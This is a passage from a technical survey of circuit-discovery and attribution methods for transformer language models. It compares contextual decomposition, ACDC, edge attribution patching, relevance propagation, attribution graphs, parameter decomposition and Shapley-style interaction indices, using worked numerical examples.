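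Neither version gives a rule for layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before every attention layer and every MLP. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift δ. The division is the difficult step because the standard deviation depends on β and γ together.

Earlier work offers two solutions, and they can give very different results. Kersten and colleagues normalise β by itself:

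β′ = LN(β) − δ

γ′ = LN(β + γ) − LN(β) + δ

This keeps any trace of γ out of β, but it also enlarges a small β to the size of a full activation. If β = (0.01, −0.01) and γ = (3, −3), with a scale of 1 and no shift, the layer's output and LN(β) are both (1, −1). The whole output is then attributed to β and none to γ, although β supplied about 0.3% of the input. Jin and colleagues, who applied their sampling method to the transformer BERT, instead divided β by the standard deviation of the whole vector for short phrases, on the assumption that a short phrase barely affects it. In the example, this gives about (0.003, −0.003) instead of (1, −1). They reported better results this way.

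A single head usually supplies a small part of the residual stream, so Jin and colleagues' assumption suits CD-T better. But anyone who reimplements CD-T from the papers has to make this choice, and it can change β by a factor of 300 in one step.

### From scores to a circuit

Once β and γ reach a target component t, Hsu and colleagues compare their sizes. For a source head s and a set of targets T, the relevance score is

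R(s, T) = sum over t in T of ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. With β = (1, −2) and γ = (3, 3), the ratio is 3/6 = 0.5. The first version used the average absolute value of β, without dividing by γ. Dividing allows for the fact that some targets have larger activations than others, but a target with a very small γ can dominate the sum. When the target is the model's output, Hsu and colleagues say that it is usually better to apply the task's own measure to β, such as the logit difference it produces, although their printed algorithm uses the ratio throughout.

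The search works backwards from the output:

1. Compute the mean output of every head over the reference dataset, and make the model's output the target.
2. Score every head upstream of the target, by splitting its output and carrying the split forward.
3. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit, for example the top 5%.
4. Try removing each head from the circuit. Accept the removal if the remaining circuit performs better on the task, and repeat until no removal helps.
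5. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full model, or no better than in the previous round. Otherwise make the newly selected heads the targets and return to step 2, until no heads remain upstream.

The first version had no pruning. It took a fixed number of heads in each round (six in the main experiment) and continued until it reached the input. Hsu and colleagues ran it separately on 20 reports and kept the heads that appeared most often at each level.

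Step 4 is an ablation experiment because it measures a circuit's performance by ablating every head outside it. Decomposition supplies the candidate heads, and ablation helps to decide which of them stay. The two steps can conflict. The relevance score ignores sign, so it selects the negative name movers. But ablating a head that lowers the score of the right answer improves performance, so the pruning rule as printed would tend to remove them. Hsu and colleagues also describe pruning more loosely, as removing the heads with the least impact, and in some experiments they did not need to prune.

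Each decomposition takes about as much computation as one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network), and often less, because the analyst can store the activations before the source head and stop once the split reaches the target. It uses less than three times the memory of a forward pass. The total computation grows in proportion to the number of heads and the number of examples. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so scoring all of them against the output on the 25 sentences that Hsu and colleagues used for the indirect-object task takes 3,600 decompositions. Treating a head's output at each token as a separate unit raises the number to 54,000 for sentences of 15 tokens.

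Patching one head also takes about one forward pass, so CD-T is not inherently faster than plain activation patching. The speedup that Hsu and colleagues report in the first version is relative to path patching, a variant that isolates the direct effect of one component on another and needs two passes per source. On the pathology model, building one level of the circuit took 1 hour 52 minutes with CD-T and 3 hours 37 minutes with path patching.

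However, the two methods measure different effects. A head can affect the logits directly, by writing to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later heads and MLPs write. CD-T carries β along all of these routes and reports the total. Hsu and colleagues called this total a direct effect in the first version of their paper, but in the final version they acknowledge that it includes both kinds of effect and that the algorithm does not distinguish between them. A high score against the output therefore does not show whether a head writes the answer itself or passes information to a head that does. The search returns a set of heads without the connections between them.

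### Judgement calls

Hsu and colleagues present CD-T as a set of equations "with no approximations", in contrast to attribution patching, which saves time by estimating the effect of each patch linearly. The description is accurate in that sense, and β and γ add up to the real activation at every step. But the size of β and the resulting circuit depend on several choices that the equations do not determine.

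The reference dataset determines what counts as a deviation. For the indirect-object task, Hsu and colleagues average over the sentences with three random names that Wang and colleagues had designed for mean ablation, so β mainly reflects which names appear. For a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, they average over 100 impossible sentences in which the second year belongs to an earlier century. For a task of predicting variable names in code, they average over examples with randomised names. A different dataset would give different scores. For example, if a head's output is 5 and its mean is 4 over the task's dataset but 1 over general text, β is 1 with the first and 4 with the second. These datasets are carefully constructed for each task, although Hsu and colleagues say that CD-T needs no manually crafted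 examples.

The threshold determines how many heads enter the circuit in each round. In their main comparison, Hsu and colleagues varied it from the 90th percentile, which adds 14 or 15 of the 144 heads, to the 99th, which adds one or two. They found that the distribution of scores varied too much for any single threshold to suit every case, and they left finding a better rule to future work. Because selected heads become the next targets, the threshold also affects which heads can be added in later rounds.

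Scores from different layers tend to differ in size because of the numerical effects of carrying the split through the network. To correct for this, Hsu and colleagues divide each score by the average for its layer. The normalised score measures a head's contribution relative to the other heads in its layer, not its absolute size. Suppose one layer has a head with a score of 0.05 and eleven heads with 0.01, while all twelve heads in another layer have 0.5. After normalisation the 0.05 becomes 3.75 and each 0.5 becomes 1, so the head with a tenth of the raw score ranks first. If many heads in a layer contribute equally, the search may miss all of them.

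The last adjustment concerns β and γ with opposite signs. Large values that cancel can make the calculation unstable after many layers, so Hsu and colleagues set one of the two to zero and give the other their sum. They do not say which part takes the sum, so β = 5 and γ = −4 could become either β = 1 and γ = 0 or β = 0 and γ = 1. The reset also helps when a ReLU neuron outputs 0, because the earlier rule could assign 2 to the group and −2 to the rest, and the reset makes both zero. But it also erases real opposition between the two parts. If the rest of the network contributes 3 to an activation and the source head lowers it by 2, giving the sum to the larger part leaves γ = 1 and β = 0. The head's contribution is then recorded as zero, even though it reduced the activation by two thirds.

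The sum is exact whatever choices the analyst makes. Avoiding a linear estimate removes one source of error, but it does not make β an exact measure of a head's causal effect. The better argument for CD-T is that its rankings agree closely with circuits researchers found by hand.

### A signed score without counterfactual prompts

The relevance score measures how large a contribution is, but not whether it helps. A head that pushes towards the wrong answer scores as highly as one that pushes equally strongly towards the right answer. Hsu and colleagues list this as a limitation, but also consider it useful for finding components such as the negative name movers.

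Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, object that this makes the score unsuitable for classifying ordinary text, where it can select large contributions that are irrelevant to the label or oppose it. They wanted to find the heads that a language model uses to judge the sentiment of Indonesian sentences, so they could retrain only those heads for related languages. Their task also had no obvious reference dataset, because no simple swap removes only the sentiment from a natural review, the way swapping names in a template sentence changes only the names.

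They compute the mean over 75 natural sentences, 25 each of negative, neutral and positive. An unbalanced set would put part of the signal into γ. Suppose a head outputs +1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, and there are no neutral ones. A balanced set gives a mean of 0, so β is +1 or −1. If 80% of the set is positive, the mean is 0.6, and β becomes +0.4 for positive sentences and −1.6 for negative ones. The head would then appear four times as important for negative sentences as for positive ones.

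A balanced mean is still less precise than a matched one. If the reference sentences differ from the input only in their names, β contains little besides the effect of the names. With unrelated reviews as references, β contains everything that distinguishes this sentence from an average one, including its topic and style, so the score has to separate the sentiment from the rest.

At the output, Nur'aini and colleagues do this by comparing what β adds to the logit of the correct label y_c with what it adds, on average, to the other labels:

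R(s, t) = β(y_c) − average of β(y) over the other labels y

If β adds 2 to "positive", 0.5 to "neutral" and −0.5 to "negative", the score is 2 when "positive" is correct and −0.5 − 1.25 = −1.75 when "negative" is correct.

At an intermediate target there are no logits yet, so they project β onto a direction that represents the correct label. They take this direction from the unembedding matrix W_U, which converts the final residual stream into logits and holds one vector for each token:

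v = W_U(y_c) − average of W_U(y) over the other labels y

R(s, t) = (β · v) / ‖v‖₂

The denominator is the length of v, so only v's direction affects the score. Suppose v points along the first of two axes. A β of (4, 1) then scores 4, and a β of (−4, 1) scores −4, although both have the same length. Projecting an activation onto such a direction is a standard technique called direct logit attribution. Nur'aini and colleagues apply it only to the part of the activation that CD-T credits to the source head, not to the whole activation.

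The projection works best for targets that write the answer directly, but the search soon moves on to other targets. Once the S-inhibition heads are the targets in the indirect-object circuit, for example, the score should measure how much a source head contributes to their signal about which name to avoid. That signal need not point towards the logit of either name, so a head that is essential to it could score near zero. Sentiment classification may depend less on such intermediate signals, but the score can't be used to check this. The score also requires a small set of possible answers. Nur'aini and colleagues note that for open-ended text an analyst would first have to define a suitable direction.

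The rest of their procedure stays close to CD-T. They select the top 10% of heads in each of three backward rounds, then try removing heads, starting with the lowest absolute scores. They accept a removal if it improves the sum of 0.7 times faithfulness and 0.3 times knockout and lowers faithfulness by no more than two percentage points. They measure both as percentages of the full model's accuracy. They chose the weights by trial on Indonesian validation data, because giving knockout equal or greater weight removed too many heads. In a Llama model with 512 heads, about 63 remained on average. Because the pruning uses faithfulness and knockout to select heads, high scores on these measures are partly a result of the selection, and are weaker evidence for the signed score than they would be if the pruning had not used them.

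## Other ways to attribute an output to internal components

CD-T estimates a head's effect by splitting activations. A more direct approach is to cut the connections between components and measure how the output changes. Some faster methods approximate this change. The methods differ most in how they treat a network's nonlinear steps.

### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. The edge from node u to node v is u's term in the sum that forms v's input. An experimenter can replace that term with its value on a corrupted prompt while every other component still receives u's real output.

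1. Start with all edges, and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. Replace one of the edges entering the node with its corrupted value.
3. Compare the output probabilities with those of the full model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise restore it. Then test the next edge.

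ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a span of years with a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC runs the network for every test, so it doesn't need to approximate the nonlinear steps. However, it tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. If either of two edges is enough on its own (an OR), ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, whereas it keeps both if both are needed (an AND). The result also depends on the values that replace the removed activations. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly when it used corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

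ACDC's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It runs a forward pass for each edge, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The published algorithm tests each edge only once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components, although Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe the growth as exponential in the number of nodes.

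### Replacing each removal with a gradient

Syed and colleagues proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every replacement at once:

score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation on an edge and L is a performance measure such as the logit difference. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass on the clean run supplies the gradients. A single backward pass is enough because all edges into a component add to the same input and so share a gradient. The k edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit. Because edges are scored independently, the circuit can include edges that do not connect to one another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer ACDC.

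EAP assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value. Syed and colleagues tested this on a small model that completes Python documentation, and EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so they infer that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the weak correlation of about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) would by itself produce a slope close to 0.531 if the estimates and the real effects had the same spread. The results therefore show that individual estimates are unreliable, not that they are generally too large. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the match with the hand-found circuit.

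EAP gives a component a score of zero when the output is flat around the clean activation, even if replacing that activation would change the output. Suppose a component's activation z affects the output through f(z) = min(z, 1), and z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope of f at 3 is zero, so the score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

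Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring inputs. It averages the slope over the path between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and zero between 1 and 3, so the average is ⅓ and the score is (0 − 3) × ⅓ = −1, which is the true change. In practice, the method estimates the average from a few points on the path. Hanna and colleagues use five, which here would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 only at the first, so the estimate is −0.6. With 50 points it would be −0.96.

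The same flatness prevents EAP from using the KL divergence as its measure. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so every gradient there is also zero. EAP-IG can use it because most of the points where it takes gradients lie away from the clean run.

In a full network, EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the compute required grows with m but not with the number of edges. But blending the inputs changes all activations together, so the score is no longer guaranteed to equal the effect of patching one edge.

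The two gates show the difference. Let a and b be activations between 0 and 1, with output ab for AND and a + b − ab for OR. When both are 1, the gradient for each is 1 under AND and 0 under OR, so EAP gives the same results as removing one part at a time. If the blends move a and b from 0 to 1 together, the average gradient for each is ½ under both gates, so the scores now add up to the correct total of 1 but don't distinguish AND from OR.

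### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output logit and passes it backwards. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 6 and 2. Basic LRP passes relevance through a nonlinear function unchanged, whatever the function's slope, so the component in the min(z, 1) example would receive the full output of 1.

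Attention multiplies weights by values, so LRP needs a convention for dividing the credit between them, just as contextual decomposition does. One version, AttnLRP, passes relevance through both the softmax and the product, while another, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) ran both on 100 indirect-object sentences to measure how much the second "John" contributed to favouring "John" over "Mary". It received 2.1% of the positive credit under AttnLRP and 26.2% under CP-LRP. They argue that when the rules disagree like this, nobody can say what a score means or which rule is better.

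### Every component as a lookup

Chen, Plaat and van Stein propose a related method, UNPACK, that uses one form for attention heads and MLPs:

output = φ(S) U

Here U is a list of vectors, and φ(S) gives how much of each vector the component selects. In an attention head, the vectors are the values at each token, S holds the attention scores and φ is the softmax. In an MLP, each neuron has a fixed output vector, S holds the neurons' inputs and φ is the ReLU or GELU. UNPACK keeps every φ(S) at the value it had in the actual run, so the output becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights. Each score in S is also a sum over earlier components, because they all add their outputs to the residual stream.

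The procedure first measures how much each component adds directly to the target logit. It divides that credit among the component's vectors, and then among the earlier components that produced each vector or its score. It repeats this until all credit reaches the token embeddings. At an attention head, the query, key and value each get a third of the credit by convention.

When queries and keys were traced separately, the S-inhibition heads typically ranked first on the query side among the earlier heads feeding the name movers, but only tenth on the key side. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that these heads act by changing the name movers' queries, an effect that CD-T's equations largely miss.

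UNPACK ignores how strongly a selection responds to its score. If one token has an attention score of 12, of which a component supplied 2, and all other tokens score 0, removing the component would barely change the attention weight, which is already close to 1. UNPACK still gives the component a sixth of the key-side credit for that token. Chen, Plaat and van Stein therefore say that the method measures contribution, not causal effect. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. Recognising them as a constant background required matched sentences with three different names, so a comparison prompt was still necessary.

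UNPACK also changes the division when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4, dividing by their sum would assign them 5 and −4 times the incoming credit. UNPACK instead uses a denominator of at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 7.2, so the shares are 0.69 and −0.56. This keeps the scores stable but loses 86% of the credit in this example.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein call the strength of each edge an "interaction score". It measures how strongly one component influences another's selections, and is different from the interaction I(A, B). In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores had within-layer rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the harm from cutting a component's connections.

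### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large units, and single neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace each MLP with a transcoder, a much wider layer trained to give the same output with only a few active units. These units are called features, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Polish surnames. The training minimises

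‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z holds the feature activations and λ sets how strongly to penalise activity. A feature reads the residual stream along one vector and writes to it along another. Its direct contribution to a later feature at the same token is its activation times the overlap between the vector it writes and the vector the later feature reads. The activation depends on the prompt, but the overlap is fixed by the weights. If the activation is 2 and the overlap 1.5, the contribution is 3.

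In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used this idea to draw attribution graphs, which link the features active on one prompt to each other and to the output. In their version, a feature can write to the outputs of all later MLPs. They trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the trained features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts.

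That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so for each prompt they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes with no inputs. They also freeze two quantities at their values on that prompt: the attention weights and the denominators in the normalisation layers. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own activation threshold. Every feature's input is then an exact sum of its incoming edges, each of which is

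A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the source feature's activation and w(s → t) is the sum of all linear routes to the target, including those through the frozen attention heads.

The numbers match the original model's exactly on that prompt, but the mechanism may still differ. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing features. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature from the original model. When they compared whole patterns of activation, the discrepancies grew from layer to layer.

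Freezing the attention weights leaves out of the graph every effect that works by changing them. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.9 and copies a value of 10 from it, for an output of 9. If an earlier feature raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.9, removing that feature would lower the output to 1. The graph attributes the full 9 to the value and has no edge for the 8 that the feature added by raising the weight. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to it. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

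Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored part of the missing information. They expanded each attention score into a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. Each term belongs to a pair and does not have to be divided between the two features. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

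However, the expansion explains only the scores before the softmax, not the competition between tokens that the softmax creates. To identify which heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features without approximating the MLP. As a result, the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied.

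### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ reads one direction in its input (v) and writes one direction in its output (u), and Δ is a small remainder. A second network predicts how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these importances down while requiring that the model's output stays the same when unneeded pieces are partly or wholly removed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method, which chose the removals at random, to GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues also use an optimiser to search for the removals that damage the output most.

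If piece A adds 5 to a logit and piece B subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the pieces rated unimportant at once would allow both to be rated that way. An adversary can choose to remove just one and shift the logit by 5, so training has to rate both as important. But if A and B can each produce the output alone, rating only A as important is enough, because the output survives whatever happens to B. Training against an adversary therefore exposes pieces that cancel but can still miss one branch of an OR.

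Bushnaq and colleagues studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Decomposing 24 of its matrices yielded 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were active at each token. With only the important pieces running, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about 8% to 12% of its training. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation but 25.3 after 160, so resistance to deliberate damage was limited. The researchers don't want complete resistance, because an adversary can also add up harmless noise from many unused pieces, and they have no firm answer on how much resistance is enough.

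Their best argument for the adversary comes from the sentence "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without an adversary found six pieces that raised this to 0.895 on their own, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose how far to remove the others. A search with an adversary kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six pieces were sufficient when the others were fully off, but they did not account for what the others do when only some are running.

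Bushnaq and colleagues connect the pieces into a graph by multiplying a source piece's activation and importance by the gradient of the target's activation. They acknowledge that this "abstracts away" nonlinear interactions by "summarizing them into a single number". That number holds only for the prompt on which they measured it. The gradient also understates the effect of removing the source when a softmax is saturated. Their early checks suggest that pieces in MLPs interact fairly simply, but they call this far from definitive.

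One of their ablations shows that whether two pieces interact can depend on the scale used to measure the output. On a prompt with an open angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowered it to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The interaction is 0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = 0.192, so the pieces appear to depend on each other. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)), the interaction is −0.03, so the two effects are almost exactly additive.

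### The methods compared

| Method | Unit | Treatment of nonlinearity | Cost | Are interactions visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition (CD-T) | Attention heads | Splits each step by a fixed rule | About one forward pass per source head | Only by comparing a group's score with its members' scores |
| ACDC | Edges between heads and MLPs | Runs the real network | One forward pass per edge | Indirectly: it keeps both branches of an AND and one of an OR |
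| EAP | Edges | Straight-line estimate from the clean run | Two forward passes and one backward | No |
| EAP-IG | Edges | Averages gradients between the two prompts | About m forward and backward passes | No: they are divided among the edges |
| Relevance propagation | Usually input tokens | Divides relevance by a rule for each layer | About one forward and one backward pass | No |
| UNPACK | Heads, MLPs and tokens | Fixes every selection at its actual value | One forward pass, plus scores for pairs of components | No, but it separates query, key and value routes |
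| Attribution graphs | Transcoder features | Replaces MLPs, freezes attention weights and normalisation | Training the transcoders, then one backward pass per target | Not in the original graphs; the extension shows query–key pairs |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | Pieces of weight matrices | Tests removals in the real network, then uses gradients for the graph | Training the decomposition, then gradients for each prompt | Joint removals shape the pieces, but each edge is one number |

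## Scores for the interaction between parts

A method that gives each component one number has to divide up every effect that depends on several components at once. The alternative is to score the interaction itself, which for two components is I(A, B). With three components, the interaction between A and B may depend on whether C is working, so one number for the pair is no longer enough.

### The Möbius expansion

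The Möbius expansion writes an output as a sum with one term for every subset of the parts. Let Y(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S work. The term for a single part is its effect when nothing else works, I(A) = Y(A) − Y(∅), and the term for a pair is I(A, B). For three parts it is

I(A, B, C) = Y(A, B, C) − Y(A, B) − Y(A, C) − Y(B, C) + Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C) − Y(∅)

The general rule, which Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, is

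I(T) = sum over all subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · Y(S)

where |T| is the number of parts in T. Adding up the terms for all subsets of T gives back Y(T). Here is an example with three parts:

| Parts working | Output | Möbius term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
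| A, B and C | 8 | 8 − 5 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 − 0 = 3 |

The terms add up to 8, the output with all three parts. C adds nothing alone or with only one other part, but adds 3 when A and B both work. This three-way term of 3 is also how much C changes the interaction between A and B, which is 2 without C and 8 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 5 with it.

The sign of a three-part term is harder to interpret than the sign of a two-part term. If three parts form an AND, the only non-zero term is I(A, B, C) = 1. If they form an OR, each single part has a term of 1, each pair has a term of −1, and all three together have a term of +1. The three-part term is therefore the same whether the parts are all required or all redundant, and only the terms for single parts and pairs distinguish the two cases.

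Cross-terms among larger groups of parts can also be assigned in different ways. In the example, A's own term is 1, the term it shares with one other part is 2, and the term it shares with two others is 3. A receives 1 if it gets only its own term, and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 if it gets every term that includes it. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members, so A receives 1 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 3.

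### Two indices based on the Shapley value

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over different contexts. To compute it, we treat A and B as one unit, put this unit and the other parts in a random order, and measure the interaction with only the parts that come before the unit working. In the example, C comes before the pair half the time, so the index is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. In the expansion, the index is the pair's own term plus a share of every larger term that includes the pair. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of a set T in the index of a smaller set S as I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), which here is 3/2.

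For single parts, this index is the Shapley value. Those values already add up to the output, so the scores no longer do once they include pairs, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) presents an index that does keep the sum. The analyst first chooses the largest size of group to score. Each smaller group's score is its Möbius term. For a group of the largest size, the analyst puts all parts in a random order, measures the group's interaction when only the parts that come before all its members are present, and averages over orders. If pairs are the largest groups, C comes before both A and B in a third of the orders, so the score for A and B is ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 5 = 3.

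| | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius terms (the remaining 3 belongs to all three) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, up to pairs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The disadvantage of the Shapley-Taylor index is that a pair's score depends on the size of the largest group scored. If the analyst scores triples as well as pairs, the pairs' scores fall from 3, 1 and 1 to 2, 0 and 0. If pairs are the largest groups scored, both indices give A and C a positive score, although the two interact only when B is working.

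### Interdependence from contextual decomposition

Saphra and Lopez built an interaction score from contextual decomposition. They decompose an LSTM's hidden state three times, with word A, word B and both words as the chosen group, and compute

interdependence(A, B) = ‖β_AB − (β_A + β_B)‖₂ / ‖β_AB‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the length of a vector. If β is (1, 2) for A, (2, −1) for B and (3, 4) for both, the difference is (0, 3) and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The numerator is the length of the pair's Möbius term, with β as the output. Because a length has no sign, the score doesn't distinguish words that need each other from words that duplicate each other. It can also become very large if the two words' contributions nearly cancel, since the denominator is then small.

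Saphra and Lopez used the score to test whether an LSTM combines words according to their grammatical relations. They trained a one-layer language model on Wikipedia text and ran it on sentences whose grammatical structure was known. Syntactic distance is the number of grammatical links between two words. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

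Words close together in a sentence had higher interdependence, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs with the same number of words between them. They also separated content words, such as nouns, from function words, such as "the". Within these groups, interdependence generally fell as syntactic distance grew, and the trend was clearer for words further apart in the sentence. This suggests the score reflects grammatical structure. But grammatically linked words also tend to occur together more often, and separating two broad word classes controls for that only roughly.

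They then tested how high interdependence relates to learning. They created an artificial language in which one symbol predicts another after an intervening sequence, as "either" predicts "or". In one version of the training text, the same intervening sequences also appeared elsewhere, so the network could learn them separately. Networks trained on this version learned the rule faster but applied it poorly when the intervening sequence was new. The interdependence between the opening symbol and the familiar sequence was high, which is consistent with the network having tied the rule to those sequences.

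### When pair scores miss a three-way interaction

Aghilar and colleagues prove that pair scores can miss an interaction among three inputs. Their example is three-input XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a random bit replaces any missing input. If any input is missing, the expected output is ½, whatever the others are. The output is 0 or 1 when all three are present. All Möbius terms for single inputs and pairs are therefore zero, and the term for all three is +½ or −½.

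The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of this term, so each pair scores +¼ when the output is 1 and −¼ when it is 0. Aghilar and colleagues find that other indices, including Shapley-Taylor, give every pair a score of zero. Neither result shows that all three inputs are needed, because unrelated inputs would also score zero, and two inputs that interact without a third could also score ¼. The change of sign is misleading too, because analysts usually interpret a negative score as duplication, and these inputs never duplicate each other.

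The zero for Shapley-Taylor holds only if the analyst also scores triples, in which case the triple's score of ±½ reveals the interaction. If the analyst stops at pairs, the formula from Kang and colleagues gives ±⅙ for each pair. The theorem therefore concerns reports that contain only pair scores, and the full expansion does not have this problem. Aghilar and colleagues describe the result as an exact failure in the smallest example of its kind. They extend it only to cases where every term below the third order is zero, so other cases would need their own analysis.

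Their remedy is a method called Stochastic Hi-Fi, which gives each part three scores. It measures how much adding the part reduces the model's prediction error in every possible context, meaning every combination of the other parts. The three scores are:

- **Unique:** the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundant:** the gain when the part works alone, minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergistic:** the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when the part works alone.

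The three add up to the largest gain. The table applies these definitions to the gates, where the gain is the rise in output. It also applies them to XOR, where the expected squared error is ½ until all three inputs are present and 0 afterwards.

| | AND | OR | ADDER | Three-way XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when the part works alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest gain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
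| **Unique** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Redundant** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Synergistic** | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The split distinguishes parts that need others from parts that others can replace, and it can record both for the same part, where a single signed number might cancel them out. The three scores don't show which other parts are involved or how many there are. For example, a member of a two-way AND has the same profile as a member of a three-way AND. To learn that XOR needs all three inputs, an analyst has to look up the context in which the largest gain occurred.

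Measuring error instead of output also accounts for some of the improvement. If the Shapley interaction index used the reduction in error, every pair in the XOR example would score +¼ whatever the output, so the misleading change of sign would disappear.

The unique score can be negative if a part makes predictions worse in some context. Aghilar and colleagues keep the sign because it can indicate a backup component. They tested the method on artificial data with eight inputs whose roles were known. The estimated scores correlated with the true values at 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for synergy between pairs. They also applied the method to attention heads in GPT-2.

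### The number of subsets

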